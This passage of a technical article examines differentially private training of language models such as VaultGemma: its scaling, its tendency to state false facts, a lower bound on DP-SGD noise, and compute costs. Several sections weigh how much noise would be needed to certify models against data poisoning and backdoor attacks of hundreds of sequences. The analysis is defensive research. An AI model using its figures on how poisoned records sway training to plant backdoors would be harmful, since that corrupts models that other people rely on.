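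They also found a point beyond which more computing stops helping. With 100 million training sequences and ε = 1, a model of 114 million parameters trained with about 10²⁰ operations did about as well as any larger run, whereas ordinary language models keep improving with more computing. Even when the guarantee was relaxed to ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against detecting a record, the best ratio of tokens to parameters was still more like the one for ε = 1 than the one for ordinary training.

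The predictions are based on models that fill in missing words, but VaultGemma predicts the next word. Google adapted the method and predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%.

### Private models state more false facts

When private language models fail to learn a fact, they often make something up instead of leaving it out. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles and measured the share of claims that the real articles supported.

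| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 43.2% | 39.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4% | 50.3% |
| GPT-2 | 27.7% | 39.1% |

VaultGemma and GPT-2 scored about the same, even though VaultGemma had probably trained on the science articles, which all date from after GPT-2's training. Gemma 2 2B trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma, so the data doesn't explain its lead over VaultGemma, but its larger size might.

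Fine-tuning had a smaller effect with differential privacy. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on AI topics that were new to it. Its score rose from 32.9% to 37.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 33.8% with private fine-tuning at ε = 16. At ε = 8 it was 31.6%, no better than before fine-tuning. Another language model did the scoring, and it often disagreed with human judges about individual claims. The human judges also found more unsupported claims from the private model.

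One explanation is that noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. Ramesh and colleagues measured this spread directly and found that it grew as ε fell.

The same study also measured how often a fact must appear before a private model learns it. GPT-2 was trained for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, one appearance per pass was enough. At ε = 30, the model needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts even with 60. It would also have failed to learn a false fact planted in the same words. However, an attacker can choose text that produces more useful gradients, which an honest author has no reason to do.

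### The least noise that DP-SGD can use

Better training methods can reduce the cost, but *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* proves that the noise multiplier can't fall below a certain level without giving up strong privacy. The theorem covers one pass over shuffled data, split into M batches. Either the noise satisfies

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

or an observer can detect a record's presence with rates of false alarms and misses that add up to at most

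1/2 + 1/(2√(4π ln M))

For CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, M is 390 and the minimum σ is 0.29. If σ is lower, the two error rates add up to at most about 56%, compared with 100% for guessing.

In the proof, the observer tests for the record by measuring the M noisy sums along the record's gradient and looking at the largest. Without the record, every sum is pure noise, and the largest is usually no more than about √(2 ln M) standard deviations above zero. The record shifts one sum by 1/σ standard deviations. If that shift is larger than √(2 ln M), the sum with the record will often exceed what noise alone usually produces.

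The theorem assumes a very powerful observer, who sees every noisy sum and knows what all the other records contributed. It also assumes that the record's gradient has the full length C. The same minimum σ applies to independent sampling, although the observer's guaranteed advantage over guessing is only about 63% as large. The minimum falls slowly as datasets grow. With batches of 256, it is 0.24 for ImageNet and 0.17 for a dataset of 5.8 billion images.

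The result means that when σ is near the minimum, a privacy bound must allow a single poisoned record to have a large effect. In the CIFAR-10 example, one record can raise the probability of some outcome from about 10% to 55%. That outcome may depend on the intermediate sums, which most poisoners never see, so the theorem doesn't prove that one poisoned record could have this large an effect on a finished model.

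Meeting the minimum doesn't provide good privacy either. At σ = 0.29, ε is at least 19.5 after one pass and at least 219 after 25. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 25 passes still fell from 82.2% without clipping or noise to 43.4% with both. For a text classifier with 136 million parameters, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 82.6%.

The theorem sets a minimum σ, but accuracy depends more on σ divided by the batch size. In the same experiments, σ = 0.33 reduced accuracy from 79.5% to 61.9% with batches of 512, and σ = 0.45 reduced it from 54.5% to 48.3% with batches of 4,096. The drop in accuracy shrinks as the batch grows, although the largest batches allowed too few steps for good accuracy even without privacy. De and colleagues reached 81.4% accuracy at ε = 8 with far more noise than the minimum, so the theorem doesn't set an upper limit on accuracy.

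### Computing costs

Computing a separate gradient for every record can take a lot of memory. For a model with a billion parameters, one gradient takes about 4 gigabytes at 4 bytes per number, so storing all the gradients for one of VaultGemma's batches would take about 2 million gigabytes. The trainer therefore has to process a few records at a time and keep a running total.

Large batches add more computing. Google trained VaultGemma on 2,048 of its own AI chips, each of which processed four sequences at a time, and each update to the model took 64 rounds of processing. Google also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make larger batches feasible. Randomly varying the batch size added little computing, because padding made up less than 2% of each batch.

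VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens in training, or 53,000 per parameter. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Ordinary training at 20 tokens per parameter would need less than a thousandth of that, though many developers now train small models on much more text. On ImageNet, the DP-SGD run that reached 32.4% accuracy took four days on 32 Nvidia H100 processors.

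A certificate multiplies the computation by the number of models that vote. Training a thousand VaultGemmas would take about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and if they all gave the same answer, the certificate would cover about 50 poisoned sequences. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* calls the computation manageable in many settings, since the models can train in parallel and the certification happens offline. This claim is plausible for the paper's small image classifiers but not for a large language model.

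### The noise that a realistic attack would require

The certified CIFAR-10 classifiers used σ = 3, and covering 500 poisons would take about ten times as much noise. At that noise level, μ is 0.0047. If each honest image pushes the model towards a pattern with strength 0.1C, the combined push from all 5,000 images of a class is 2.4 times as strong as the noise. The push towards a pattern shared by only 500 images, such as an unusual breed of dog, is about a quarter as strong as the noise. The model might still learn the broad classes, but it would miss much of the variety within them.

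Large datasets make this trade-off less severe. The 660 sequences in a 250-document attack are a tiny share of VaultGemma's roughly 12.7 billion, so a model kept from learning patterns that rare could still learn most common knowledge. But VaultGemma is already far less accurate than ordinary models, and extending its protection to 660 sequences would take six times as much noise.

Training adds noise to the gradient for every parameter, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. In VaultGemma's average gradient, that length is about 0.04C. Extending the protection to 660 sequences would raise it to 0.23C, and extending it to the 4,600 sequences produced by seven copies of each document would raise it to 1.6C. The average clipped gradient can't be longer than C and is usually much shorter. Noise in directions that hardly affect the output does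 little harm, so these lengths don't translate directly into lost accuracy.

More data could replace the extra noise. Covering 660 sequences with the same noise, batch size and number of steps would take about 13 times as much text, or 170 trillion tokens. McKenna and colleagues estimate that even at ε ≈ 10, an ordinary privacy target, training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, each contributing one sequence.

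### When privacy is wanted anyway

A hospital or phone company may need differential privacy regardless of the risk of poisoning. The clipping and noise it already uses also limit the effect of poisoned data without reducing accuracy further or requiring more computing, even if that limit covers only a few dozen records.

The loss of accuracy also varies by task. Private fine-tuning at ε = 8 lowered the accuracy of Llama's film-review classifier by less than two points, because the base model already handled English well and the task was simple. Accuracy falls much more when private training has to teach a model new facts, as the Wikipedia experiments showed.

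Protecting each person instead of each record limits poisoning better, but it also reduces accuracy further or requires more computing. McKenna and colleagues note that the dataset size must then be the number of people. For a platform with a million users who each wrote 100 posts, that size is one million, not 100 million.

A trainer who cares only about poisoning has less reason to accept these losses, because partition voting gives certificates without adding noise, and filtering or clipping alone often preserves more accuracy. A privacy guarantee that leaves the model useful usually puts no meaningful limit on the damage that hundreds of poisoned examples can do.
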